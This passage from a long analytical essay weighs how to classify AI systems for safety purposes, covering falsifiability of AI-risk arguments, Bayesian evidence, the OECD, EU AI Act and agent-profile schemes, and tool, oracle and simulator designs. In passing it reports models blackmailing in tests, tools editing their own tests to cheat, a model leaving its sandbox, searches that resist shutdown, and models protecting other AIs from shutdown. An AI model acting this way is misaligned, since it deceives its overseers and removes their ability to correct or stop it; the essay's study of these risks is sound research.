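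The two labels may not be the right ones to choose between. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that developers first train models on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives the models human-like concepts, such as honesty and harm. A model could have these concepts and still have drives that no person has.

Other defenders drop the word "alien". S.K. argues that keeping AIs with human drives safe could be as hard as stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism would have been. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter called alien preferences a red herring, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Another replied that this is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. That seems right, and the new argument may well be better, but it needs its own evidence.

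The two sides also disagree about how strongly good behaviour counts as evidence. According to the supplement, a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its drives, because the developer trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. A closer comparison might be a colleague whom the office pays to bring cookies, since the cookies would then reveal little about the colleague's generosity but would not be evidence of a plot either.

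The supplement also warns that what we learn from language models may not carry over to superintelligence at all. If so, neither the six bad cases nor the friendly conversations are evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Elsewhere on the book's site, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* locates a model's real drives in whatever machinery picks the "mask" it wears, rather than in any one mask. This could be true, but most behavioural tests could not check it, so evaluators would have to look inside the model.

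In 2024, Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* had attacked this sort of appeal to past results. In its parable, the spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme dismisses all theory and points out that every investor so far got back 144% of their money after two years. The record is real, but it supports a forecast only if we assume that whatever produced the payouts will continue. The same caution applies to inferring the safety of future systems from the good behaviour of present ones. Yet a sceptic can also make a prediction that can be checked before the scheme collapses, that an auditor will find the payouts coming from new deposits, and Barnett and colleagues are asking for something similar.

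One commenter on the forum objected that many arguments about AI risk are logical, not empirical, and that the behaviours in question may not appear until systems are very capable. But a valid argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true, and the premises here include claims about what training does to a system's drives, which need empirical evidence.

### Whether falsifiability is symmetric

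Before the essay appeared, Barnett had made the same complaint in online forums about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. One defender replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories, and therefore symmetric. If pessimists and optimists predict the same events until superintelligence arrives, neither theory is falsifiable relative to the other, so the optimists cannot fairly single out the pessimists. The defender compared the pessimists to people who say that a fire will grow and kill a dog. If the fire grows, that refutes anyone who said it would go out, but not someone who expects it to grow and the dog to somehow survive.

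A critic replied with an example. One theory implies that the sky is green, and another that it may or may not be green. Looking at the sky can refute only the first, so falsifiability isn't symmetric.

The critic and the defender are using the same word in different senses. The critic uses it in Popper's sense, which concerns whether a single theory rules anything out. The defender uses it for whether an observation could favour one theory over another, which depends on both theories and is symmetric between them. The defender is right that evidence which can't separate the pessimists from the optimists gives neither side an advantage, but a theory that rules out nothing is still defective, as the critic says, whatever its rivals are like.

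Defenders also argued that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, we can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat us without being able to predict its moves. Critics replied that forecasters who can predict an outcome can usually predict some of the steps leading to it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand. The chess example is also a weak analogy, because our confidence in Stockfish comes from its long record of games, and superintelligence has no record.

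### Duhem and Lakatos

Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To predict something about an AI system from a typology, we need a generalisation G ("tools do not conceal errors"), an assignment A ("this program is a tool") and assumptions M about the measurement, such as that the test would detect concealment. If G, A and M together imply a result that we don't observe, we can conclude only that at least one of the three is false. Rejecting A, as the defender of tools did, is sometimes correct.

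Astronomers have used this freedom both well and badly. When Uranus deviated from the orbit Newton's theory implied, they proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury deviated from its orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. The two proposals looked equally reasonable beforehand, but astronomers could tell them apart by searching for the planets independently of the orbits.

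Evaluators can treat excuses for AI systems in the same way. If a class of models behaves well in tests, a pessimist may say the models recognised the tests or, as S.K. suggests, saw no chance of success and so did not try. Evaluators can check the first excuse by making the tests more or less obvious and seeing whether behaviour changes. The second is harder to check safely, but how a model behaves when given a simulated opportunity it believes is real would be some evidence.

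Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, judged *research programmes*, series of theories that develop over time, rather than single theories. Each programme has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Lakatos accepted such adjustments. He called a programme progressive if they lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures afterwards. By this standard, it was reasonable to try making a subclass of tools that can edit their own tests. The change would have been progressive if the remaining tools had turned out not to cheat.

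Whether the case for AI doom is progressive depends partly on what counts as a new prediction. Some supporters claim credit for predicting that AIs would follow an instruction literally but miss its purpose. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues disputes this, citing a 1998 paper about a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The program was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Researchers therefore knew of the phenomenon before Yudkowsky wrote about it, and predicting more of it does little to support the claim that AIs will kill everyone.

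Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, since it may recover. Historians can accept this, but a company that has to decide this month whether to release a model can't wait to see if the programme recovers.

### Penalising vagueness by degree

Bayesians replace Popper's yes-or-no question with one of degree. They ask how probable each of two theories made the observed result. The ratio of the two probabilities is the factor by which we should multiply our odds between the theories.

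Suppose a coding assistant fails at a task and may then report the failure, ask for help, stop without comment or fake a success. A vague scheme gives each of these four outcomes a probability of 0.25. A sharper scheme assigns the assistant to a class whose members usually report failures, and gives reporting a probability of 0.7 and the other outcomes 0.1 each.

| What the assistant does | Vague scheme | Sharp scheme | Effect on the odds |
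|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the failure | 0.25 | 0.7 | 2.8 to 1 for the sharp scheme |
| Any one of the others | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.5 to 1 for the vague scheme |

The vague scheme cannot be refuted, since it allows every outcome, but it still loses support relative to the sharp scheme whenever the sharp scheme is right. The factors multiply over independent trials. If seven assistants out of ten report their failures, the evidence favors the sharp scheme by a factor of about 86 (2.8 multiplied by itself seven times, divided by 2.5 three times). If only four do, it favors the vague scheme by a factor of about 4. The sharp scheme has to be right about 47% of the time to break even in the long run.

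The same arithmetic can be applied to the six cases of misbehaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a model had a 30% chance of blackmailing someone in a certain test if it had human drives, 20% if it had alien ones and 5% if developers could easily make AIs nice. Seeing blackmail would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by a factor of 4, and human drives over alien ones by a factor of 1.5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory of alien drives with easy niceness, while Barnett and colleagues compare it with human drives, so both could be right about what the evidence favours.

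Bayesian reasoning also stops people from counting only the results they like. Suppose we consider the alien theory and a rival equally likely, and the probability of misbehaviour in a stressful test is 0.9 if the alien theory is true and 0.6 if the rival is. Seeing misbehaviour raises the probability of the alien theory from 50% to 60%, but seeing none lowers it to 20%. Anyone who counts the six cases as support must therefore accept that a clean record in the same tests would have counted against the theory, perhaps more strongly.

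All of this depends on people stating their probabilities before they see the results. Neither side has done so for the six cases, and people can choose probabilities afterwards to favour almost anything.

### What survives of the demand

The strict version of Popper's demand fails because one counterexample rarely refutes a claim about a class whose members only tend to behave alike, and a claim that nobody can test may still be true. A weaker version still places obligations on people who want to use a typology as evidence.

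Evaluators should fix the rule of assignment before testing, and the rule should not refer to the failure they are testing for. Suppose they test 20 tools, find that two cheat, and decide that those two were never tools. The remaining 18 have a perfect record, but only because the evaluators removed the failures. If they choose the next system by the original rule, their best estimate of its chance of cheating is still about one in ten.

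They should also say which results would lower their confidence, and by how much. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini urges people to make predictions about AI that are refutable and calibrated, with a stated level of confidence, so that they can later tell whether they were confidently wrong or only guessing. This applies equally to a vendor who says retrieval tools don't invent cases and to someone who says AIs have alien drives.

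These obligations are hardest to enforce for claims about systems that nobody has built. Someone who thinks that present training methods produce alien drives should be able to give odds on how present models will behave in some new test. If they decline because present models are too different from future ones, they can't cite today's misbehaviour as support for their theory either. They may still have a good argument from how training works, but very high confidence would require every one of its premises to be nearly certain. The same applies to an optimist who is sure that future systems will be safe because today's chatbots are polite.

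## The practical view: a classification serves a purpose

The American philosopher John Dewey argued that people classify things in order to act. He used the example of cherry trees, which woodworkers, orchardists, artists and botanists will each sort differently for their own reasons. A woodworker may group the trees by their timber and an orchardist by their fruit, and neither is mistaken about the trees. On the practical view, we should judge a classification by how well it serves the purpose people made it for. A classification of AI systems might then be a good one even if it doesn't help anyone predict how those systems fail.

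Dewey thought some groupings were better than others. Once a cabinetmaker has decided what to build, some ways of sorting timber will help and others will get in the way, whatever the cabinetmaker believes. Dewey also didn't call an idea useful just because it suits somebody. We judge a road by whether travellers can get along it, not by whether it suits a highwayman. Similarly, a scheme for deciding which AI systems need oversight isn't good just because vendors can easily avoid its strict classes.

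Mökander and colleagues apply Dewey's argument to companies, which can't wait for an agreed definition of AI before deciding which systems their ethical principles cover. They concluded from interviews in the biopharmaceutical industry that organisations struggle even to list the AI systems they develop or use.

The practical view still requires some induction. Sorting timber by grain helps a cabinetmaker only if boards with the same grain behave alike when planed. But the purpose determines which similarities matter, and for some purposes those similarities may have little to do with how often a system fails.

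### Sorting by prime numbers

A scheme can cover every case and still be useless. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, give the example of classifying risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Every case falls into exactly one class, anyone can apply the rule, and it will never go out of date. It would therefore do very well on two of Mökander and colleagues' criteria, simplicity and stability, and fail only on fitness for purpose. Critch and Russell say a taxonomy of risks is useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions.

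Their own taxonomy covers harms from AI to society as a whole and sorts them by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and whether they meant it. The method comes from safety engineers, who start from an outcome they want to avoid and ask branching questions that together cover every case. This produces six types of risk, including one in which nobody in particular is responsible. The other five depend on what the technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions.

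The "flash crash" of 2010 belongs to this last type. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell point out that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in an earlier taxonomy, assumed that an AI system's creators share a single intention, so his taxonomy had no obvious place for such a case.

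Accountability seems to pass their test here. An inspector who examined each trading program separately might find nothing wrong with any of them, so regulators would also need to watch how the programs interact. But for more extreme risks, Critch and Russell rely on fictional stories, such as one in which fully automated companies trade with each other until they use up the farmland and drinking water that people need. A story can make a type of risk easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that sorting risks by accountability has helped anyone prevent one.

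### Three schemes for governing AI

The OECD (2022) designed its framework to help governments describe AI systems, for instance in public registers or incident reports. The earlier draft had four dimensions. The final version has five because it splits "context" into People & Planet (who uses the system, who is affected, and whether they can opt out) and Economic Context (such as the industry and whether essential services depend on the system). Each dimension contains several questions, but the framework does not combine the answers into an overall judgment, and the OECD left risk assessment to later work.

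One question concerns autonomy, which the OECD divides into four levels. At the lowest level, a person can use or ignore the system's output. A system with low autonomy acts if a person agrees, one with medium autonomy acts unless a person vetoes it, and one with high autonomy acts without human involvement.

The EU AI Act attaches legal duties to its classes. It bans some practices outright, imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, and requires providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For a system in a regulated product to count as high-risk, it must generally be a safety component, and the product must need an independent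 conformity assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed both the dates and the boundaries of these classes. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Lawmakers gave two reasons, both unrelated to how the systems behave: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

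The lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, because they thought the old one might make too many systems high-risk. A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. If a manufacturer uses the same image-recognition program to prevent accidents in one product and to check the finish on the paintwork in another, the program may be a safety component only in the first.

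The same regulation bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not sell a system intended for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. In the second case, the classification depends partly on the system's behavior, which an evaluator can test.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a scheme that covers only agents and gives each one a profile of four scores from 0 to 5. *Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction, on a scale they adapted from the one for self-driving cars. *Goal complexity* runs from pursuing a single goal directly, through breaking a goal into many subgoals and balancing them, to generating new subgoals. *Generality* runs from one task, such as a single game, to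 every mental task people can do.

*Efficacy* combines how much an agent can change its environment with the kind of environment it acts in. In effect, an agent gets 1 point for constrained impact, 2 for intermediate and 3 for comprehensive. It gets no extra points for acting in a simulation, 1 for acting through people and 2 for acting on physical objects. An agent that can only observe scores 0. Comprehensive impact in a simulation therefore scores the same as constrained impact on physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these scores as rough heuristics. A program that moves money between accounts by itself is hard to place, because it acts neither through people nor on physical objects.

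They score four systems as follows.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each score is meant to guide a different decision. Agents with higher autonomy need closer monitoring, and those with higher efficacy need stricter safety requirements. As goals become more complex, simply comparing instructions with results is no longer enough, and evaluators may have to look inside the model. Generality affects whether rules for one industry are enough. A profile changes when a developer gives the same model new tools or memory, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reassessing agents regularly for each deployment.

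People who study the governance of agents disagree about what to include. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed publications and found no generally accepted definition. They excluded 552 papers on physical devices such as autonomous vehicles and drones, whose governance they consider different. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, count a Waymo car as an agent. On the practical view, both choices can be reasonable, because someone writing rules for office software can ignore cars, while someone comparing how much oversight different machines need should probably include them.

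### A credit scorer in all three schemes

One example is a system that scores loan applicants using their payment histories and a set of rules, then passes its recommendation to a bank employee. The OECD and the EU both address this use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not rate such a system, but their definitions suggest roughly how they would rate it. AlphaGo is a useful comparison, although the OECD classified a later version, AlphaGo Zero.

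| | Credit scorer | AlphaGo or AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Low autonomy; may affect rights; essential services depend on it | High autonomy; no effect on rights; essential services do not depend on it |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Game-playing is not among the high-risk uses named above |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | About 1 for autonomy, goal complexity and generality; 2 or 3 for efficacy | 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity, 1 for generality |

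The credit scorer is barely an agent, but EU law puts it in a strict class. AlphaGo plans long sequences of moves by itself, yet a regulator has little reason to worry about it. The two classifications are compatible because EU lawmakers were asking where mistakes could do serious harm, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were asking how a system acts.

The schemes do conflict over the word "autonomy". The OECD puts AlphaGo Zero at its highest level of autonomy because nobody has to approve its moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo only a middling score because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. People have to do the same for AlphaGo Zero, so the difference between the two programs doesn't explain the disagreement. We therefore can't use "this system has high autonomy" as a premise in a safety argument until we know whose scale it refers to.

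If the bank let the scorer reject applicants without a human decision, its autonomy level under the OECD's classification would rise from low to high, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy score would probably rise too. Its legal class would stay the same because it would still be used to assess credit, even though no employee would be there to catch a mistake.

### Whether people assign the same class

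A classification can't guide action consistently if two officials put the same system in different classes. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports an early experiment on this by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET tested frameworks that came out of discussions with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security.

CSET recruited 361 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In two rounds in 2020, they read short descriptions of systems, including a missile defence system, an iceberg detector and a credit scorer, and made 1,831 classifications. CSET assigned each person at random to one of the frameworks in that round. Frameworks A, B and C covered only autonomy and impact. They described impact as high, medium or low but used different labels for autonomy:

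- A used high, medium, low and none.
- B used significant, some and minimal.
- C used action, decision and perception, according to whether the system acts by itself, recommends an action for a person to take, or only flags information.

Framework D, based on a draft of the OECD's framework, had nine dimensions. Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65% chose the level that experts had chosen.

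Respondents using Framework C reached both thresholds for 44% of the judgments, counting each system's autonomy and impact separately. Those using Framework D reached consistency for 51%, but only 43% counting just autonomy and impact. People found impact easier to judge than autonomy. Under Framework C, they agreed on the impact of five of the eight systems, but on the autonomy of only two. Individually, they matched the experts on 73% of impact judgments and 48% of autonomy judgments. Guessing among the three levels would have matched about 33%, so they did somewhat better than chance on autonomy.

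Aiken concludes that people judge autonomy better when the levels are called action, decision and perception rather than high, medium and low. This is plausible, since "decision", unlike "medium", describes something a person can look for. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Framework C also had shorter definitions than A and no "none" level. Respondents using Framework B, whose labels were as vague as A's, were also about as accurate individually as those using C. There were only eight systems, so agreement on one more would raise the rate for autonomy by 12.5 percentage points. The effect of a written summary of the levels is clearer. CSET tested Framework A with and without one in the same round, and people did better with it.

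Respondents who said they were familiar with AI were no more accurate than the rest. Eleven US government employees did slightly better than the public, matching the experts 58% of the time compared with 52%, but they too agreed less often on autonomy than on impact. Aiken treats accuracy as the weaker of the two measures because the experts sometimes disagreed among themselves.

The OECD ran a similar survey in June 2021. It received over 850 responses, but only 151 people completely classified one of its seven example systems. The table gives the average agreement on some of the questions.

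| Question | Possible answers | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone identify people from the personal data? | 2 | 85% |
| Can users opt out? | 2 | 78% |
| Does the system put human rights at risk? | 3 | 70% |
| What type of AI model is it? | 3 | 59% |
| How autonomous is it? | 3 | 56% |
| Are the data good enough for the purpose? | 3 | 52% |

Agreement is easier when a question has only two answers, so the fairest comparison is among the last four questions. Respondents again agreed more about a system's possible effects than about its autonomy or construction. For the credit scorer, agreement was high on the risk to human rights, but no more than half of respondents gave the same answer about autonomy.

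Specialists have trouble classifying the credit scorer too. The experts in CSET's study decided that it did not perform a critical activity. Asked nearly the same question, the OECD's experts said that disrupting it would affect essential services. They also classified it under "human language technologies", which is odd for a system that works from payment records.

These surveys are several years old, and most of the systems in them did one narrow job. The OECD found that people agreed less on how to classify more general systems; voice assistants, for example, were harder to classify than credit scorers. If that pattern holds, people would probably disagree more about a current model that answers questions in one window and runs a team of software agents in another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that their dimensions still need consistent measures.

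Agreement isn't enough to make a scheme good, of course. Everyone would agree about the prime numbers.

### Directing scrutiny without predicting failure

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 AI systems and can inspect 100 of them. Lawmakers have classed 100 as high-risk because a failure where they are used would cost €1 million, while a failure in any of the other 900 would cost €10,000. Every system has the same 5% chance of failing, and an inspection always prevents the failure. Knowing a system's class therefore doesn't help the regulator predict whether it will fail, so the classification scores 0 bits on the measure used for the inductive view.

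The legal class is still useful. If the regulator inspects the 100 high-risk systems, it prevents five failures on average and saves €5 million. If it picks 100 systems at random, it will inspect on average 10 high-risk systems and 90 others, and save about €545,000. The classification makes the inspections about nine times as valuable because it predicts how much a failure would cost. If the regulator could afford only 20 inspections, though, the legal class would not help it choose among the 100 high-risk systems. It would need a classification that predicts which of them are more likely to fail.

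The AI Act's high-risk class appears to work roughly this way. The European Union lists the dangers the requirements address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. Any AI system may have these faults. A credit scorer isn't necessarily more biased than a film recommender, but its bias can prevent someone from getting a loan.

So a system isn't unlikely to misbehave just because it isn't high-risk. A classification by use puts two models together if companies use them to write the same kind of software, even if one leaves its sandbox far more often, as Mythos 5 did compared with Mythos 5.2. A provider can also conclude that a system whose use is on the high-risk list is exempt because it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider has to document that assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning, but until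 someone checks it, the exemption is only evidence of what the provider believes.

EU lawmakers seem to recognise that one classification can't serve every purpose. The 2026 regulation provides for a second one, a list of codes that specify which systems an independent assessor is competent to examine. Some codes refer to the product or to biometric uses, and others to the underlying technology. Technology matters a great deal when choosing who should inspect a system, even though it makes no difference to whether a credit scorer is high-risk.

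Some legal classes are as odd as grue because they, too, depend on a date. A provider that lawfully sold the first unit of a high-risk system before a cut-off date may generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design doesn't change significantly. A rival that launches an equivalent system the day after the cut-off has to comply. Nobody would expect the date itself to affect how the systems fail, but companies need a clear way to know which rules apply to a product they have already designed, and the date provides one.

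The law could eventually make the date predictive, because providers that have to manage risks and test for accuracy may build more reliable systems than those that don't. Researchers could test this by comparing high-risk systems launched shortly before and after the cut-off. They would have to allow for companies that rush their weakest products to market to escape the rules.

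## The design view: how a system is built limits how it can fail

Two credit scorers can both be high-risk under the AI Act even if they are built in completely different ways. On the design view, we should instead classify systems by how they are built, because a system's design can rule out some failures altogether. For example, we don't need to test programs that have no internet connection to know that they can't send email. This kind of argument can even cover systems that nobody has built yet, which have no record of failures to generalise from.

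Some arguments about AI rely on much subtler limits than a missing connection. Some people have argued that a system that only recommends actions can't take over the world, and others that a system trained only to predict text has no goals of its own. They usually infer how the whole system will behave in use from a fact about one component or one stage of training. Most of the disputes are about whether that inference is sound.

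### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute worried about powerful agents, and Karnofsky suggested that developers could build powerful tools instead. *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) quotes his definitions of the two. Both systems start by calculating, from a data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. An agent then carries out A. A tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions score well on P.

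Suppose someone asks an AI system how to prevent human suffering, and it finds that killing everyone and curing all diseases would each work. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would list both and its user would pick the second. The tool's calculation is no better than the agent's, so the tool's safety depends entirely on the user's choice.

Armstrong objects that real plans would not be so easy to read. A plan might consist of thousands of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, so the user would have to rely on the tool's summary. Writing a good summary is then "nearly the entirety of the problem". If developers define a good summary as one that people will later agree with, the tool might describe a plan to lobotomise everyone as a cure, since the victims might be unable to disagree. Developers can't solve this by choosing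 the best of several summaries from the tool, because they don't know the underlying plan. They could train the tool on toy problems and make spot checks, but Armstrong thinks this would add little security.

Armstrong also points out that a tool's users can stop a plan halfway, and that this affects which plans score well. A plan that began by killing people one at a time would score badly, because the users would stop it after the first few deaths. The best-scoring plans would be those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Some of these plans would be good, and others would only be appealing.

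In the discussion that followed, some readers replied that this confuses two designs. One system reports the plans that would give the highest P if people carried them out. Another chooses the message that will lead to the highest P once people have read it. If engineers ask for a sturdy bridge, the first system describes the sturdiest bridge they could build. The second might flatter the engineers or hide the cost if that makes a sturdy bridge more likely to get built, so only the second design rewards misleading users.

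This reply seems right, though the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A useful plan has to allow for how people will react, since a plan for a bridge is of little use if the town will vote it down. Once P depends on people's reactions to the plan itself, the first design starts to turn into the second.

Another reader proposed limiting the information a system receives. A mathematical oracle would receive only some axioms and a statement to prove, and its operators would reset it after every problem. Even a very intelligent system could hardly work out from a few axioms who its operators are or how to manipulate them. This is a good design argument, but another reader noted that such a system would discover only mathematics. It would need physics to design machines and information about people to advise on policy, and each addition would make it more useful but weaken the argument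 for its safety.

### Bostrom's four types

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a fuller scheme in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling the types "castes".

| Type | What it does | Why it might be safe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | People can confine it and restrict its output | Its answers may mislead or manipulate people |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | People can reconsider between commands | One command may be enough to cause a disaster |
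| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-term goals without further orders | It doesn't depend on its operators' judgment | Nobody may be able to correct it if its goals are wrong |
| Tool | Does a job, without a design that aims at goal-directed behaviour | It has no goals to pursue against anyone | A powerful search may produce the plans an agent would |

Bostrom's reply to Karnofsky concerns the last row. Ordinary software is safe partly because programmers understand how it solves a problem. A powerful tool would instead search a huge space of possible solutions for one that meets some formal criterion, and a solution can meet the criterion in a way nobody intended. In one experiment he cites, an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The winning circuit worked as a radio receiver instead, with no oscillator of its own, and picked up signals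 from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

The search itself could also cause trouble. A sophisticated program may plan how to search, including which data to gather and how to use its computing power. If it looks for the plan most likely to find a solution, it may come up with one that starts by acquiring more computers and preventing people from switching it off. An agent with a goal in the world would plan the same way, though nobody gave the program such a goal.

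How much this matters depends on the kind of search. A participant in an online reading group on the book described a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that meet a list of conditions. A user can pause it at any point and predict its next step exactly, even without knowing its final answer. Neural networks are much less transparent. Training is a search through possible networks, so it may produce an agent even if the developer meant to build a tool. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in 2019 and pointed out that such an agent's goals may differ from the criterion used in training.

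Another participant objected to the castes themselves. The group's organiser, Katja Grace, had arranged them by how goal-directed they are and how closely people oversee them. The participant liked this but thought it made the castes unnecessary, since they are arbitrary thresholds on a few of the many dimensions along which systems vary. The participant preferred to ask what a particular system can do and which restrictions suit it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel now do this for agents, using four scores.

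The objection holds for these four types. A system that carries out small commands, asks permission for large ones and answers questions is partly a genie and partly an oracle. But a design argument needs only one feature that rules out some failure, not a complete set of types.

The way a user interacts with a system may be the wrong feature to classify it by. A third participant imagined a route-finding service that gives drivers different routes to reduce congestion and learns from what they do next. If it gets credit for quick arrivals and no penalty when a driver never arrives, it may learn to favour dangerous roads. The service would still look like a tool, because drivers would ask for a route and be free to ignore it, but training would now reward it for its effects on the world.

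### GPT as a simulator

"Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, fits none of Bostrom's types. In the first stage of training, GPT learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training scores these predictions by the same −log q rule that evaluators can use for forecasts of failures, and adjusts the model's weights to lower the average score. To generate new text, software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

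janus called the trained model a *simulator* and the people and processes that appear in its text *simulacra*. The model is like the laws of physics, and a character in its text is like a person who obeys those laws. A student who fails an exam obeys the laws of physics throughout, but nobody concludes that physics doesn't know the answers. By the same reasoning, if GPT answers a question wrongly, the mistake may belong to the character it is writing and not to the model.

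According to janus, GPT isn't an agent because it will continue a story just as readily whether the hero succeeds or dies. It isn't an oracle because it predicts what people would write, including their mistakes. It can serve as a tool or follow orders like a genie, but these are only two of the many things it can do by continuing text.

One testable consequence of the scheme was that a model's abilities would depend heavily on the prompt, so a single test would often underestimate them. There was already good evidence for this. Presenting a list-sorting task as Python code had raised GPT-3's accuracy by 400%, and reordering the examples in a prompt had raised accuracy on some tasks by up to 30%.

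An agent that wanted to predict text well might try to make the world's text more predictable, or resist being switched off. janus expected neither from GPT, because during this stage of training it never generates text whose effects could feed back into its weights. janus contrasted GPT with an image generator trained to fool a second network. One such generator, which drew anime characters, always hid their hands, because hands are hard to draw convincingly. The generator's own output determined which pictures it was judged on, whereas GPT had no control over the texts it had to predict.

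janus admitted one exception. Because of the way these models process text, training shapes the work done on one token partly by how much it helps with later ones. The model therefore prepares for future predictions, but this still doesn't give it any influence over which text comes next.

Critics objected that training a model to predict text doesn't make it a simulator. Yudkowsky pointed out that prediction can be much harder than imitation. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The person who wrote the page only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it perfectly has to factor the products. So a good predictor might need abilities that none of the writers had, and the objective doesn't determine how it achieves them. It might represent the writers in detail or use methods that resemble nothing in the text.

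One of janus's defenders distinguished two readings of "GPT is a simulator". The first is that repeatedly sampling tokens from GPT is a simulation, in which the text is the state of the world and the model supplies the rule for changing it. This is true only because it describes what the software does. The second is that GPT works by internally representing the physical world and running it forward. If that were true, we could infer a lot about how the model might fail, but it is a hypothesis about the network's contents that the training objective doesn't establish.

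janus later wrote that the essay mostly made obvious and uncontroversial points. That fits the first reading, but it also makes the type less useful in a safety argument. Attributing a threat to one of GPT's characters doesn't tell us how often such characters will appear.

janus also made a specific claim that turned out to be wrong. As evidence that a predictor can outperform the examples it learns from, the essay cited the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to act by predicting recorded sequences of actions, and reported that it had matched the best methods after learning from random behaviour. One of the researchers who had worked on it replied that, on random data, it reached only 4% of the performance it achieved with expert data. A predictor may still surpass its examples in other settings, but this one was poor evidence for it.

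### What reinforcement learning did to the type

The simulator argument for safety applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers now train models further by reinforcement learning, in which people or another program reward some of the model's responses. The effects of the model's own output therefore feed back into its weights, which janus argued did not happen.

Under special conditions, a model can go through this training and remain a predictor. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π₀(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible new model gives x a probability proportional to

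π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of how likely some piece of evidence would be given x, this is Bayes' rule, and the new model predicts text conditional on that evidence. But janus noted that developers used much smaller penalties, such as 0.001 in work by Anthropic, which amounts to counting the same evidence 1,000 times. Suppose the original model assigns the same probability to two responses, and one earns 0.01 more reward. The better response becomes about 1% more likely than the other if β is 1, but about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.001. Developers stop training well before the model reaches this optimum, so the result also depends on the path that training takes.

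Using a model as an agent further changes what kind of system it is. Software can now run a model in a loop, give it tools and return the results of its actions as new text, as with Fable 5.2's prototype operating system. If training has adjusted the assistant to succeed at tasks and it appears in nearly every conversation, evaluators will need to worry about the same failures as with any other agent, even if we still call the assistant a character.

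Training a model to predict text may not be harmless. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, but easy to explain as imitation of people, who protect others like themselves. If he is right, a model can pick up drives from its training text before any reinforcement learning. His explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the behaviour was observed, and other explanations might fit too.

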